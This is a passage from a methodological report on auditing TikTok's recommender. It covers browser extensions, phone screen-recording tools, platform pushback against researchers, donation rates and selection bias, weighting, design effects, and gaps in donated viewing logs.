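The effect is probably stronger in a short, supervised session. Participants in the Illinois study watched TikTok for two ten-minute sessions, some of them on a laptop the researchers supplied. They had to limit how long they read comments or browsed elsewhere, and the researchers rejected anyone who failed attention checks or had unusually low viewing times. The viewing-time rule removes people who ignored the task, but it may also remove people who normally swipe that fast. Chen and colleagues' participants had no such task and kept the extension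 for a median of 133 days, so they had more time to return to their usual habits.

The evidence on whether the software itself disturbs people is better. Extensions can alter a feed as well as record it, so researchers can run randomised experiments without the platform's help. In an experiment with 1,256 users of X, Piccardi and colleagues delayed the first loading of the feed by about three seconds, and only 24 participants mentioned the delay afterwards. In *SILC*, participants gave a median engagement rating of 5 out of 7 whether or not the extension had secretly reordered their videos. People evidently overlook small technical changes, but they may still be conscious that researchers are watching. Auditors could test for this by asking participants for a data package and comparing the weeks before and after installation, since the extension can't have affected the earlier weeks.

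### When desktop viewing can stand in for phone viewing

A desktop extension does not record what a participant watches in a phone app. AI Forensics' *Unveiling TikTok's Dual Persona* notes that people mostly use platforms such as TikTok on mobile devices, whereas most research on their algorithms uses browsers. For an audit, the most important figure is how its own participants' viewing is split between phones and computers. The log from someone who watches TikTok on a computer only during lunch breaks may differ greatly from the rest of that person's viewing.

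Researchers can estimate how much of a participant's viewing an extension captures by combining it with data donation. Suppose a participant's donated data lists 2,300 views in a week and the extension recorded 230 of them. If the donated data covers every device on which the participant used the account, the extension captured 10% of the viewing. The researchers can then compare the topics, creators and times of day in the two sets. Piccardi and colleagues suggest a simpler check, which is to compare the likes that an extension recorded with all of the participant's public likes.

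Viewing speed may also differ between devices. Participants in the Illinois study got through one video every 19 to 27 seconds on a computer. The donated histories in the same study averaged 332 videos a day, which would take about two hours at that speed. The donors may have been heavy users, or they may have swiped faster on their phones. We can't tell which from the averages, which is a reason not to estimate phone viewing from a short desktop session.

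The feeds could also differ because a recommender can use the device, place and time of day in its predictions. AI Forensics set out to test this by performing the same actions at the same time in TikTok's phone app and on its website, from the same IP location. NGI's *The TikTok Observatory* describes a related plan to combine Tracking Exposed's TikTok software with a phone system from Junkipedia, a media-monitoring organisation. Such a test also needs pairs of identical accounts on the same type of device, to measure how much their feeds differ by chance. Only a larger difference between the app and website feeds would suggest that the device has an effect.

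Until researchers have made such a comparison, desktop data are safest for claims about the website. They can show that a platform recommended a certain kind of video, or that two groups of desktop users received different feeds. They are a poor substitute for phone data when measuring total exposure, late-night viewing or session length, which depend on when and where people use their phones.

### Recording a feed on a phone

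Phone apps are more closed than websites. Piccardi and colleagues explain that modifying an official app may break the platform's terms, and that app stores don't allow researchers to distribute altered versions. Many apps also use certificate pinning, which makes them reject any connection that doesn't present the certificate they expect. This blocks most attempts to read the data on its way to the phone. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) intercepted the TikTok app's traffic, but on simulated Android phones running accounts the researchers had created. Real participants would be unlikely to do their everyday scrolling on one.

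The most direct alternative is to record the screen. Revealing Reality's *Infinite Scroll* includes a one-minute recording of a 14-year-old boy scrolling through TikTok, which he uses for an average of three and a half hours a day. A recording shows exactly what appeared, for how long and in what order. It also produces hours of video that someone has to review, and it can capture incoming messages, commenters' names and pictures of friends who never agreed to take part.

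An Australian app reduces this problem by discarding most of what it records. ADM+S Centre's *The Mobile Observation Ad Toolkit* describes an Android app for studying alcohol advertising on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The app records the screen and detects which app is open through Android's accessibility services, which were designed for disabled users. It discards recordings of other apps, and image analysis then picks out the advertisements. Participants use it for two weeks, delete any images they don't want to share, send the rest and give an interview of about an hour. They are paid $100. An audit of a whole feed could also discard recordings of banking or messaging apps, but it would have to keep ordinary videos as well as advertisements, and therefore many more people's faces and names.

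Recording the text on a screen takes less storage than recording video. *A Tool for Capturing Smartphone Screen Text*, by Teng, D'Alfonso and Kostakos, describes a two-week test, with 21 participants, of software that continuously records all the text on a phone's screen. Captions, hashtags and usernames could help identify the videos in a feed, though the text would miss most of what a video shows. Without a filter, such a tool would also collect private messages, including what other people wrote.

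A computer can record more detail from a connected phone. *PersonaAct* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the Android Debug Bridge, which lets a computer communicate with an Android phone, usually over a cable. The tool synchronised video frames and audio transcripts with each viewing time, like, comment and share. The study had only two participants, who watched videos for medians of 5.0 and 7.3 seconds. Their 27 sessions covered 1,719 videos, about four days of viewing for someone who sees 400 a day. Because the phone must be connected to a computer, the method is also unlikely to capture how people scroll in bed or on a bus.

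Long-running monitoring apps require less daily effort from participants. The National Internet Observatory, a project at Northeastern University funded by the US National Science Foundation, recruits US residents to share data about their online activity. Its software includes an Android app, which gained 202 installations in a recent four-week period, according to AppGoblin's *NIO Mobile*. Once the app is installed, participants don't have to remember to start a recording. But the Observatory has set no end date for the study and no limit on how long it will keep the data, so participants agree to a much more open-ended disclosure than in a two-week study. It shares data only with approved researchers.

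### How platforms have resisted

Recording tools don't need a platform's cooperation, but platforms can make them hard to keep running. In March 2020, the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch launched a browser add-on that collected posts from volunteers' Instagram feeds. About 1,500 people installed it over 14 months. AlgorithmWatch concluded from their data that Instagram probably encouraged people to post pictures showing certain kinds of bodies. Facebook, Instagram's owner, denied this.

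In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke its ban on automated data collection. It also argued that the add-on violated the GDPR by collecting data about people whose pictures appeared in volunteers' feeds. AlgorithmWatch replied that volunteers were only sharing what Facebook had shown them, and that its server deleted other people's data on arrival. Deleting the data on arrival reduced the privacy problem but did not remove it, since the data had already left the volunteer's computer. Facebook said it would "move to more formal engagement" if they could not resolve the matter, which AlgorithmWatch took as a threat. AlgorithmWatch closed the project on 13 July and deleted its data because it could not risk a court case against such a large company. Facebook denied having threatened to sue, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

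Researchers at New York University had a similar dispute with Facebook over Ad Observatory, an extension that collected political advertisements from volunteers' Facebook pages. Facebook sent two of them a cease-and-desist letter in October 2020 and disabled their accounts in August 2021. The researchers said in WHDH's *Facebook shuts out NYU academics' research on political ads* that Facebook disabled the accounts hours after Laura Edelson, one of the two, told the company they were studying disinformation about the attack on the US Capitol.

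Clark (2021), a product management director at Facebook, wrote in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* that the extension collected usernames, links to profiles and explanations of why users saw an advertisement, including data about people who had not installed it. The researchers had declined Facebook's offer of its own data on advertising around the 2020 election. Edelson replied, in NYU Tandon's *Facebook boots NYU disinformation researchers off its platform*, that the researchers collected only advertisements, which are public. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a public advertisement can name someone who never agreed to take part in a study.

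Clark also linked the decision to Facebook's privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Samuel Levine, then acting director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, denied that the settlement had required it. The *Letter to Mark Zuckerberg from Samuel Levine* states that the settlement does not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. The letter removed one of Facebook's justifications but did not oblige the company to restore the accounts.

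Researchers who build a recording tool still face uncertainty about contracts and computer-crime law. Platforms can change their terms, and AlgorithmWatch noted that Facebook had to give only 30 days' notice. TikTok's new terms took effect on 22 January 2026, after the Illinois study had finished collecting data, so a new project can't assume that the same conditions apply. In the United States, Mozilla welcomed a 2021 Supreme Court ruling on the federal computer-crime law but warned that it was still unclear how the law applied to public-interest research. Mozilla called for a "safe harbor", a legal protection for researchers who investigate platforms without the platforms' permission.

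The EU's Digital Services Act, which lawmakers were still negotiating during both disputes, has strengthened researchers' position but has not fully resolved the question. It gives them a right to access public data, which includes most videos in a feed but not records of which videos TikTok showed to whom, and when. They can also request non-public data, but through a regulator and the platform rather than a volunteer's browser. Volunteers can agree to share their own viewing, but researchers remain responsible under the GDPR for anything they collect about other people. An extension that removes other people's names and pictures before uploading anything would be easier to defend than one that relies on the server to delete them.

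## Who takes part, and how that skews the results

Most people asked to donate a viewing log or install a recording tool do neither. The resulting error depends on how many people don't take part and how much their feeds differ from participants' feeds. Researchers can often count the nonparticipants but almost never see their feeds.

### From invitation to donation

In December 2021, Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, asked Facebook users in a German online panel to donate two small files. Of 1,092 people who completed a survey, 913 went on to a further task without yet knowing what it was. When they learned that it was a data donation, 725 of them (79%) said they were willing. Only 345 then sent a file that the researchers could link to their survey answers. That is 48% of the willing and 32% of everyone surveyed. (The paper's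 abstract says that about a third of the willing succeeded, which doesn't match its own counts.)

People dropped out for different reasons at different stages. The reasons people gave most often for refusing were privacy and fear of misuse. Of the 41 people who explained why they had failed to donate, 83% described a technical problem with downloading, unpacking or uploading the files. Participants also had to type a four-character code into each file name, and the researchers couldn't match 38 of the packages they received to a participant.

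Even so, this study had an unusually easy task, because the researchers told participants that it would take five minutes, paid them 2 euros, and drew on a panel whose members had already agreed to software that tracked at least one of their devices. TikTok users, by contrast, have to wait days for their file. In the German panel study *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms*, 49 of 845 TikTok users (5.8%) donated a watch history in the first round, compared with about 8% of Instagram and YouTube users. At TikTok's rate, researchers would have to survey about 8,600 users to obtain 500 watch histories.

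Six months later, 25 of 346 TikTok users (7.2%) donated, a rise of 1.4 percentage points. The researchers suggest that people who are asked again may trust the process more or understand it better, but with so few donors, chance could easily explain the rise. Of the 49 original donors, 41 (84%) did not donate TikTok data again. These 41 include people who skipped the second survey, as about half of all participants did, so many of them might never have been asked for data again. Only eight people supplied TikTok logs in both rounds, which is too few to study how feeds change over time.

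Panels recruited at random from the population lose people at the same steps. *From Surveys to Digital Traces* (Mulder, 2026) describes a request for WhatsApp data in the Dutch LISS panel. Of 4,800 people in the sample, 3,598 answered the survey, 929 agreed to donate and 492 did so. In later LISS studies, 40% to 60% of earlier donors donated again, while only about 6% to 10% of other members donated for the first time. A panel that asks repeatedly therefore gets data more easily, but largely from the same people.

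The table also includes two German experiments from *Can We Get Rid of Bias?* (Hase and Haim, 2024). Each rate is a share of survey respondents.

| Study | Data requested | Survey respondents | Agreed to donate | Donated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keusch and colleagues | Facebook | 1,092 | 66% | 32% |
| Hase and Haim, students | Up to four platforms | 345 | 63% | 20% |
| Mulder, LISS panel | WhatsApp | 3,598 | 26% | 14% |
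| Hase and Haim, online panel | Up to four platforms | 2,039 | 52% | 12% |
| German panel study, first round | TikTok | 845 | – | 5.8% |

Rodewald, Keusch and colleagues (2025) write in *Can't Get Enough Data?* that donation rates typically don't exceed 25% when the request follows a survey. Zhao and colleagues caution that the rates and the resulting biases may differ between platforms, so a TikTok auditor can't assume that the figures for Facebook apply.

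### What raises the donation rate

Hase and Haim tested three ways to persuade more people to donate. They required some students to accept personal help with requesting or uploading their data. The donation rate was 24% among students without help, 19% among those who had help with the request and 16% among those who had help with the upload. The sample was too small to establish that help lowered the rate, but the researchers suspect that a compulsory appointment felt like extra work. Offering personalised feedback made almost no difference to students (21% against 19%) and none to members of the online panel (12% in both groups). A video about the benefits to society also left the rate at 12%. None of these measures made donors more similar to the rest of the sample.

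The wording of appeals has had equally little effect. *Frame and Motivate*, an experiment with over 2,000 German users of YouTube, Instagram or LinkedIn, compared appeals to the public good with appeals to personal gain and found no significant difference in donations. More people started the study when the invitation described it as data donation research. The donation rate among those who started didn't change significantly, so the same number of invitations should yield more donors.

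Hase and Haim conclude from earlier research that payment is the most efficient way to raise participation, and so far the only survey design choice found to do so, though its effect on bias is unclear. Other rewards may also work. *Your 2026 Wrapped* (Wong, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, reports high donation rates among TikTok users both for small payments and for a non-monetary bundle built around a "TikTok Wrapped", a summary of the donor's own data. The feedback in Hase and Haim's experiments was less informative, since it compared the media use that people had just reported with the German average.

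*Improving Participation in Data Donation Studies* (2025) systematically reviews the factors that drive participation. Its preprint, *A Systematic Review on Willingness to Donate Social Media Data*, covers 37 articles and identifies sensitive data, privacy, lack of control and a complicated process as the main obstacles, along with individual characteristics. It recommends stronger privacy protection, a simpler and more transparent process, more control for participants, and planning for selection bias from the start.

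Many studies of data donation measure only what people say they would do. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* asked people about hypothetical donations and invited the same people to make a real one nine months later. Stated willingness and actual donation had a correlation of only 0.28. Attitudes were better at predicting stated willingness, while demographic traits were better at predicting donation. However, Hase and Haim measured both within one study and found similar predictors for each. A design that makes people more willing in principle may therefore do little to increase the number of donations.

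### Two panels that missed their populations

Zannettou and colleagues targeted their advertisements at the US, but most of their donors came from elsewhere, probably because the study paid them. Of the donors who stated their location, 52% lived in Africa, 32% in North or Central America and 3% in Europe. Of those who gave their age, 91% were 34 or younger, and more than half had at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers can't tell whether a given donor came through Facebook, Twitter or word of mouth.

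This matters because audits with sock puppet accounts have found that location and language affect a TikTok feed. The finding that 10.3% of views were of videos from followed accounts is an average across donors in very different markets, and the mix of donors matches neither the United States nor TikTok's users worldwide. Roughly 110 of the 347 donors lived in North or Central America, so even an analysis limited to the intended country would include only about a hundred people.

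The German election study by Bayerischer Rundfunk and its partners is politically skewed. According to the University of Zurich's *Your Feed, Your Choice*, they recruited donors through a public appeal and offered them a personalised analysis of their feed. Such an appeal mostly reaches people who follow the outlets that publish it, and the Washington Post's panel of readers has the same limitation.

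The campaign drew 981 completed donations, but only 688 contained a watch history, apparently because TikTok changed the structure of its data packages during the study, according to Axel Bruns's conference report *TikTok Users' Encounters with Political Content during the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025). The journalists analysed data from 681 donors. Stuttgarter Zeitung, one of the partners, describes them as mostly female, aged 20 to 30 and well educated, with very few in eastern Germany. About 80% voted for the Greens or the Left Party, compared with about a fifth of voters nationally, though the two parties probably did better among TikTok's young users.

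The journalists calculated the share of political videos in each person's feed since 1 January and averaged these shares across donors. In the average feed, 3.7% of videos had a hashtag that indicated political content. Parties and politicians accounted for 1.2% of videos and political influencers for at least 1.3%. The share of political videos was twice as high in men's feeds as in women's. Voters of the Left Party, the Greens and the Social Democrats saw many videos from one another's parties but few from the far-right AfD, the conservative CDU or the liberal FDP.

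Most donors reported a high interest in politics, so the 3.7% figure is probably higher than the share of videos with political hashtags in the average German TikTok feed. The conclusion that such videos were a small part of TikTok still holds, because less interested users should have seen even fewer. (Hashtags miss some political videos, but that is a labelling problem, separate from who took part.) The finding about left-wing voters is also fairly reliable, because it requires only that the Left and Green voters in the panel resemble others on TikTok.

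Claims about the whole political spectrum are much weaker. Wedel, Pfiffner and colleagues analysed 624 of the donated histories in a 2026 working paper, *Political content and news exposure of German TikTok users*. They estimated that about 5% of videos were political and found that most of these matched donors' own preferences. Populist or right-wing content was not disproportionately common. But if TikTok mostly shows people videos that suit their politics, a panel of left-wing voters will see little right-wing content even if TikTok promotes it heavily to everyone else. Bruns reports that views of official party videos followed the distribution of donors' voting intentions. The overall figure for each party therefore largely reflects who answered the appeal.

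The University of Zurich acknowledges that the data are not representative, but also states that left-wing content is increasingly reaching a wider audience on TikTok. A panel in which four out of five people vote for left-wing parties can't show that, because it includes only about 136 people who voted for anyone else, divided among several parties.

Public posts give a different picture. The University of Copenhagen's *AfD dominated TikTok in the German election* describes an analysis of about 48,000 videos from February 2025. The AfD appeared in hashtags more often than any other party on every day of the campaign. Both results can be true, because what people posted can differ from what donors saw. A talk by Felix Gaisbauer that drew partly on the same donations supports this reading. Bruns (2025) reports in *Supply and Demand of Political Content on TikTok in Germany* that AfD-affiliated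 accounts posted far more political content than others, while the videos TikTok supplied largely matched each user's leanings.

A fairer test of whether TikTok favours one side would compare how often left-wing voters see AfD videos with how often AfD voters see left-wing ones, relative to the number of each posted. The overall balance of the panel would then matter less, but the study would need enough AfD voters to give a reliable answer.

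### How to calculate the bias

Low participation doesn't by itself make a result wrong. Keusch and colleagues point out that bias also depends on whether participants and nonparticipants differ in what the study measures. Survey statisticians express this in a formula for the error in a simple average over donors:

bias ≈ Cov(p, y) / p̄

p is a person's probability of donating, p̄ is the average of that probability, and y is the quantity of interest, such as the political share of that person's feed. The covariance, Cov(p, y), is positive if people who are more likely to donate tend to have higher values of y. If p and y are unrelated, the covariance and the expected bias are both zero, however few people donate.

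Suppose that 10% of the videos are political in the feeds of 20% of users, and 2% are political in the feeds of the other 80%. The true average is 3.6%. If 15% of the first group donate their data but only 5% of the second group do, 1,000 users will yield 30 donors from the first group and 40 from the second. On average, 5.4% of the videos in these donors' feeds are political. The formula gives the same result, since dividing the covariance of 0.128 percentage points by the average donation probability of 0.07 gives a bias of about 1.8 points, or about half the true average.

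If both groups became twice as likely to donate, the estimate would still be 5.4%, because the mix of donors would stay the same. If only the politically interested group doubled its rate, to 30%, the overall donation rate would rise from 7% to 10%, but the estimate would worsen to 6.8%. Researchers therefore can't judge an incentive by the number of donations alone. A payment that brought in the less interested group would improve the estimate, while offering donors a free analysis of their political feed might mostly attract people who already watch politics.

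Hase and Haim found a direct link between what people view and whether they donate. In their study of news on social media, some students told interviewers that they wouldn't donate because they never used the platforms for news and so considered their data unimportant. Leaving these students out would make news look more common than it was. The French study of violent protest videos faces a similar risk, since someone whose feed was full of such videos has more reason to answer its appeal than someone who saw none.

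Bias can also differ between measures in the same panel. Keusch and colleagues found that donors and non-donors reported using Facebook equally often, but donors trusted researchers more. Among people willing to donate, donors also trusted Facebook less. With these donors, a study of how often people log in might be unbiased, but a study of how much criticism of Facebook they see might be biased.

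### What weighting can and cannot repair

Weighting counts people from underrepresented groups more heavily. In its simplest form, each donor's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the donors. In the example above, politically interested users make up 20% of the population but 43% of the donors, so each gets a weight of 0.47. The others make up 80% of the population and 57% of the donors, so each gets 1.4. The weighted average is 3.6%, the correct value.

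This correction works because the researchers know which donors are politically interested and what share of the population is. If they knew only people's ages, they could weight only by age. If political interest were equally common at every age and donation depended only on political interest, weighting by age would leave the estimate at 5.4%, because the panel would match the population's age structure but still have too many politically interested people in every age group.

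Studies suggest that this problem is common. Hase and Haim found no consistent bias in age, gender, education or income, the traits researchers most often use for weighting. But in their student sample, the share of left-leaning people was 16 percentage points higher among donors than in the full sample, and the share with high technical skills was 11 points higher. In their online panel, the differences were 8 and 14 points. *Opting in but not Donating?*, a study of Google Search donations during the same German election, found that Green and FDP voters were more likely to complete a donation even after controlling for age, gender and education, so weighting on those three traits would not have removed the difference.

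Researchers can ask participants about their politics, skills and platform use and weight by the answers, but they also need to know how common each answer is among all users of the platform. A survey panel provides part of this because people who decline to donate have already answered the questions. With an open appeal, researchers know nothing about the people who saw it and did not respond.

Weighting on the right variable may still not correct the sample if a group has few donors. If 2% of the 681 German donors had voted for a party that won 20% of the vote, each of them would have to count ten times. The feeds of 14 people would then represent a fifth of the electorate, and those 14 would still be people who answer appeals from a public broadcaster. Weighting can't represent a group with no donors. Keusch and colleagues, for instance, required a desktop or laptop, so their data contain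 nobody who had only a phone.

### Why millions of views can be a small sample

Zannettou and colleagues collected 9.2 million views from 347 people, about 26,500 each. Views from one person resemble each other, so the sampling error is larger than it would be with 9.2 million independent views. After seeing 5,000 videos from a football fan's feed, researchers learn little about other people's feeds from the next 5,000.

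Statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In this formula, m is the number of views per person and ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, the share of total variation that lies between people rather than within each person's views. ρ would be 0 if every feed were a random draw from the same pool, and 1 if each person's videos were all alike. Dividing the number of views by the design effect gives the number of independent views that would carry the same information.

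If ρ is 0.05, meaning that 5% of the variation is between people, the design effect is about 1,328, and 9.2 million views carry as much information as about 6,900 independent ones. For a share of 10%, the margin of error grows from 0.02 percentage points to about 0.7. Stronger personalisation raises ρ and shrinks the effective sample further, to about 1,700 at a ρ of 0.2.

Collecting a longer history from each donor barely improves the precision of a population average. If each donor had sent half as many views, the effective sample at a ρ of 0.05 would still be about 6,900, whereas doubling the number of donors would double the effective sample. An auditor who wants a more precise average would do better to spend the money on recruiting more donors. Longer histories are still valuable for following changes in one person's feed or finding rare videos.

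The formula also assumes that everyone contributes equally, but some donors watch far more videos than others. In the Zannettou study, a quarter of participants watched 170 or more videos a day on average and another quarter watched 41 or fewer. If researchers pool all the views, heavy users dominate the result. The German journalists avoided this by calculating a percentage for each person before averaging. Pooling estimates the share of all views that were political, while averaging by person estimates how political a typical user's feed was. Neither method corrects for who donated, and a larger sample with the same skew would make the estimate more precise but no less biased.

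### The users who had already left

People who have stopped using TikTok rarely donate their histories, which makes trends especially hard to interpret. For example, Zannettou and colleagues lined up histories by day of use and found that average daily viewing rose from 107 videos on the first day to more than 200 after 80 days. Daily time on the app rose from 29 minutes to over 50 after 120 days. Everyone in their panel was still an active user, so these figures leave out people who had quit.

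Recruiting only current users can lead to survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members who remain. Suppose 100 people join TikTok and each watches 100 videos a day. After 80 days, 60 have quit and the other 40 each watch 200 a day. The group's total viewing has fallen from 10,000 videos a day to 8,000, but a researcher who recruits only current users finds that viewing per person has doubled.

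Fewer participants had long histories, so the average for later days covered fewer people, possibly with a larger share of heavy users. The researchers repeated the analysis with only the 26% of participants who had been active for all 120 days and still found an increase. This rules out a changing mix of participants as the explanation, but not survivorship, because the 26% had also stayed with the app.

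The study also counted only days on which a participant watched something. Someone who first watched 100 videos every day and later watched 200 every second day would appear to have doubled their viewing, although their total hadn't changed. The rise therefore describes active days among people who stayed, and it doesn't show that TikTok's recommender makes the typical new user watch more.

To study that question, researchers would have to recruit people when they join the app and follow them even if they stop using it. Asking former users to donate would help less, since some have deleted their accounts and others have little reason to take part.

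### Whether relationships survive a skewed panel

Some researchers argue that unrepresentative donors skew results less than all this suggests. Ernesto de León presented the most direct evidence at a conference in June 2026, as Bruns (2026) reports in *How Representative Are Data Donations?*. De León's project invited about 4,600 members of a Dutch probability sample to donate data, and about 500 did. The whole sample was representative and researchers already knew a good deal about its members, so the project could compare donors with the rest of the sample.

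Compared with the full sample, the donors were more agreeable and open but less conscientious and extraverted. They were also older and more educated, with better digital skills and more trust in science. They leaned less to the left, the reverse of the German pattern, so auditors can't assume that donors in every country have the same political skew.

The project then tested whether relationships between variables also differed. Researchers can still measure how education relates to news reading correctly from a panel with too many educated people, if that relationship is the same for donors and non-donors. Relationships involving the use of online news, social media and search engines were often similar in the two samples, though some changed direction. De León concluded that donors are not different enough to drastically alter what researchers can infer, and that donation studies are more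 defensible than critics have assumed.

This supports using donated data in audits that compare groups. In the worked example, feeds are 10% political for politically interested donors and 2% political for other donors, exactly as in the population, so the relationship between interest and content is correct. But the overall estimate is 5.4% instead of 3.6%. Many audits report overall levels like this one, such as the share of a feed that is political, violent or from followed accounts, and these can be wrong even when the relationships are correct.

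There is also less reason to expect the same relationships among donors and non-donors in feed data. De León's project compared habits that researchers can ask everyone about, such as reading news and using search engines. Researchers can't survey non-donors about the thousands of videos in their feeds, so they can't run the same check on feed content. A feed also depends on how someone uses the app. Two people with the same age and politics may receive different videos if one has better digital skills and regularly marks videos as "not interested". If skilled users are also more likely to donate, the link between politics and feed content may differ between donors and everyone else.

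The Dutch study is also less reassuring because it had only 500 donors. The margin of error on a correlation is about 0.09 in either direction, so the study could have missed modest differences. It also started with a random sample, and researchers knew who had declined, whereas the German election study and the French protest study recruited through public appeals. Selection may be stronger in those two studies, and researchers can't compare the donors with the people who ignored the request.

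## What the viewing log leaves out, and how viewing time is reconstructed

Donated logs would be incomplete even if the panel matched the population. Platforms decide how far back a file goes and what each entry contains, and donors can delete entries before sending the file.

### How far back a log goes

*Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (Karnam, Dash and colleagues, 2025) compared the packages of the three large short-video platforms in late 2024. The table combines its results with the periods given in a more recent German panel study, *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms*.

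| Watch history | TikTok | Instagram | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period, late 2024 | About 180 days for some users, 455 for others | About 6 or 13 days | Since the user joined |
| Period, more recent paper | About three months | Seven days | Depends on the user's setting |
| Link to each video | Yes | No | Yes |
| Creator's name | No | Yes | Yes |
| Title | No | No | Yes |
| Advertisements marked | No | Yes, in a separate file | Yes |

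The period covered by TikTok's viewing log seems to have shrunk. The logs that Zannettou and colleagues collected in early 2022 went back as far as July 2020. Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) describe a limit of 180 days in *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, and the German paper gives three months.

A donated file can cover too short a period to answer a research question. The French researchers ask for TikTok histories since 1 January 2026 so that they can study the protests of September and October. If the three-month limit still applies, a file requested on 1 December 2026 starts in early September, so it covers the protests but includes almost nothing from before them for comparison. An Instagram file with a seven-day limit, requested on the same day, contains nothing from the protests.

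The period covered by the viewing history also varies between donors. Karnam and colleagues looked at 49 people who had used TikTok for at least 450 days and found both short and long histories, even among users in the same country. If researchers pool all the views, a donor with 455 days of history counts about two and a half times as much as an equally active donor with 180. *Counting How the Seconds Count*, the University of Illinois study, avoided this in part of its analysis by cutting every history to 160 days, because about a fifth of its donors had nothing older. Cutting histories makes donors comparable but discards data that researchers may not be able to obtain again.

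### Missing fields and missing accounts

The files that Zannettou and colleagues received contained no likes for a two-month period. The gap affected all 347 donors, so the researchers suspected a fault in TikTok's logging. The files also contained no records of shares before 28 July 2021. Researchers can spot a gap that affects every donor on the same dates, but a similar gap in one person's file would look like a real pause in that person's activity.

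Whole files can also be missing. Of the 100 donors in the Illinois study, only 66 supplied a usable list of likes and 54 a history of shares. TikTok explains in its documentation that a file may be empty or missing when the user has no data of that kind. A missing list of likes may therefore mean that the donor never likes videos or that the export was faulty, and it is safe to count it as zero likes only in the first case.

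Instagram's missing links are a more serious problem. Its watch history gives the creator's name and the time but no link or identifier, so researchers can't look up the video. They could study which creators appeared in a donor's feed, but not which of a creator's videos the donor saw. Instagram does supply links for the videos a user has liked.

A package also covers only one account, so it omits anything the donor watched on a second account or without logging in. People may keep a second account to separate some of their viewing from the rest, so the missing videos could differ sharply from those in the log. The log can also include videos the donor never saw, if a child or partner used the donor's phone. Researchers can ask about both problems in a survey and request a package for each account. If donors decline, researchers can still use the log to describe one account's feed, but not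 to measure a person's total exposure.

### Where a view came from

TikTok's viewing history doesn't record whether a video came from the For You feed, the Following feed, a search or a friend's message. This is probably the most damaging omission for an audit, because only the For You feed shows what the recommender chose without a specific request from the user.

Suppose a donor's log contains 1,000 views, of which 50 are of political videos and 100 came from outside the For You feed. If all 50 political views were among those 100, the recommender supplied none of them. If all 50 came from the For You feed, they made up 5.6% of its 900 views. Both cases would produce the same log. The donor saw 50 political videos either way, so a claim about exposure would still be correct. But a claim that TikTok promotes political content could be entirely wrong, even though nine-tenths of the views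 came from the recommender. The rarer the content, the fewer searches or shared links it would take to account for all of it.

The same ambiguity affects a finding about followed accounts. Participants in the study by Zannettou and colleagues followed 40 accounts on average after one day of use and 350 after 120 days, yet the share of their views that came from followed accounts stayed at about 10%. The researchers concluded that TikTok's algorithm or design probably limits such videos. Yang and colleagues also found low shares, below 15% for three-quarters of their donors, but suggested that people stay on the For You feed because it is the default, and so rarely open the feed of accounts they follow. If the log recorded the source of each view, researchers could count the videos from followed accounts within the For You feed alone.

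Searches and lists of followed accounts help identify some of the views that came from outside the For You feed. Links from friends are harder to trace because the evidence is in direct messages, which donation tools usually remove. Researchers can also exclude every view that might have come from outside the feed and check whether their result still holds. This test is demanding because it also discards many real recommendations.

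### Whether the log lists every impression

Zannettou and colleagues proposed testing whether a data package is complete by performing a planned series of actions on an account, requesting its data and comparing the data with a record of those actions. Yang and colleagues did this informally with their own TikTok use and found nothing missing. They had reason to check because Facebook had earlier admitted giving researchers an incomplete dataset.

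Karnam and colleagues ran the test between October and December 2024. A program controlled the mouse and keyboard of a desktop computer and played 20 to 25 short videos in each session, for nearly 30 sessions per platform. It stayed on each video for 15 to 60 seconds and liked some at random. The browser recorded all its network traffic, which gave the researchers an independent list of the videos the account had watched.

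TikTok's data package contained every view and every like. YouTube's contained 99.5% of the recorded activity. Instagram's contained everything from the home feed and likes on Reels, but none of the videos watched in the Reels feed. An audit that relied on this file would have missed the feed that most resembles TikTok. Instagram may have changed this since 2024, so a new study should repeat the test before recruiting participants.

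The reassuring result for TikTok covers only roughly 600 to 750 videos on one account, all watched on a computer for at least 15 seconds. Real users reject many videos much faster. The log includes some of these rejections. In the data from Zannettou and colleagues, 24% of views ended before a fifth of the video had played. But researchers can't tell from the logs how many even quicker swipes TikTok failed to record. If it left out one impression in five, all of them instant skips, users who finished 45% of the logged videos would have finished only 36% of the videos they were shown, and the recommender would appear better at guessing their tastes than it was.

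TikTok's viewing history mixes advertisements with other videos without marking them. Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's Research API*, used donated data to test TikTok's research interface. Advertisements were among the content they couldn't retrieve through it, so at least some advertisements appear in donated histories. Researchers who don't identify these advertisements will credit the recommender with videos that companies paid to place. YouTube labels advertisements in its history but doesn't keep all of them there. When Karnam and colleagues compared their first YouTube data package with their third, 12% of the original entries had disappeared. Nearly 62% of the lost entries were advertisements, and the rest were videos that had been deleted from the platform.

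Live streams have their own list in TikTok's full package, so a study that collects only the viewing history will probably miss them. It is unclear from TikTok's field list whether a stream counts as watched if it appears in the For You feed and the user immediately swipes past it.

A fuller test would use a phone, swipe past some videos within a fraction of a second and watch others for longer, and include advertisements and live streams. The script should also open videos through searches, the Following feed and shared links to find out which of these leave an entry in the history.

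### What donors delete

The German panel study measured how often donors deleted entries. In the first round, 40 of 297 donors (13.5%) deleted something, and in the second, 17 of 162 (10.5%) did. Nobody deleted anything from their TikTok watch history, likes or shares. The TikTok donors who deleted entries removed searches, comments, and the names of their followers and the accounts they followed.

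The researchers attribute this to the format of a TikTok history, which shows only times and links, so donors can't tell what a video was without opening it. Searches and usernames are readable at a glance. If the researchers are right, the completeness of these histories depends partly on donors not recognising what they contain. A tool that displayed each video's title or a thumbnail would let donors give better-informed consent, but might also lead them to delete more. The finding comes from only 66 TikTok donors, so it is compatible with a deletion rate of up to about 4%.

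Those who deleted entries usually deleted many. The table shows the average share that they removed from the parts of the package they edited.

| Platform | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 68% | 93% |
| TikTok | 43% | 50% |
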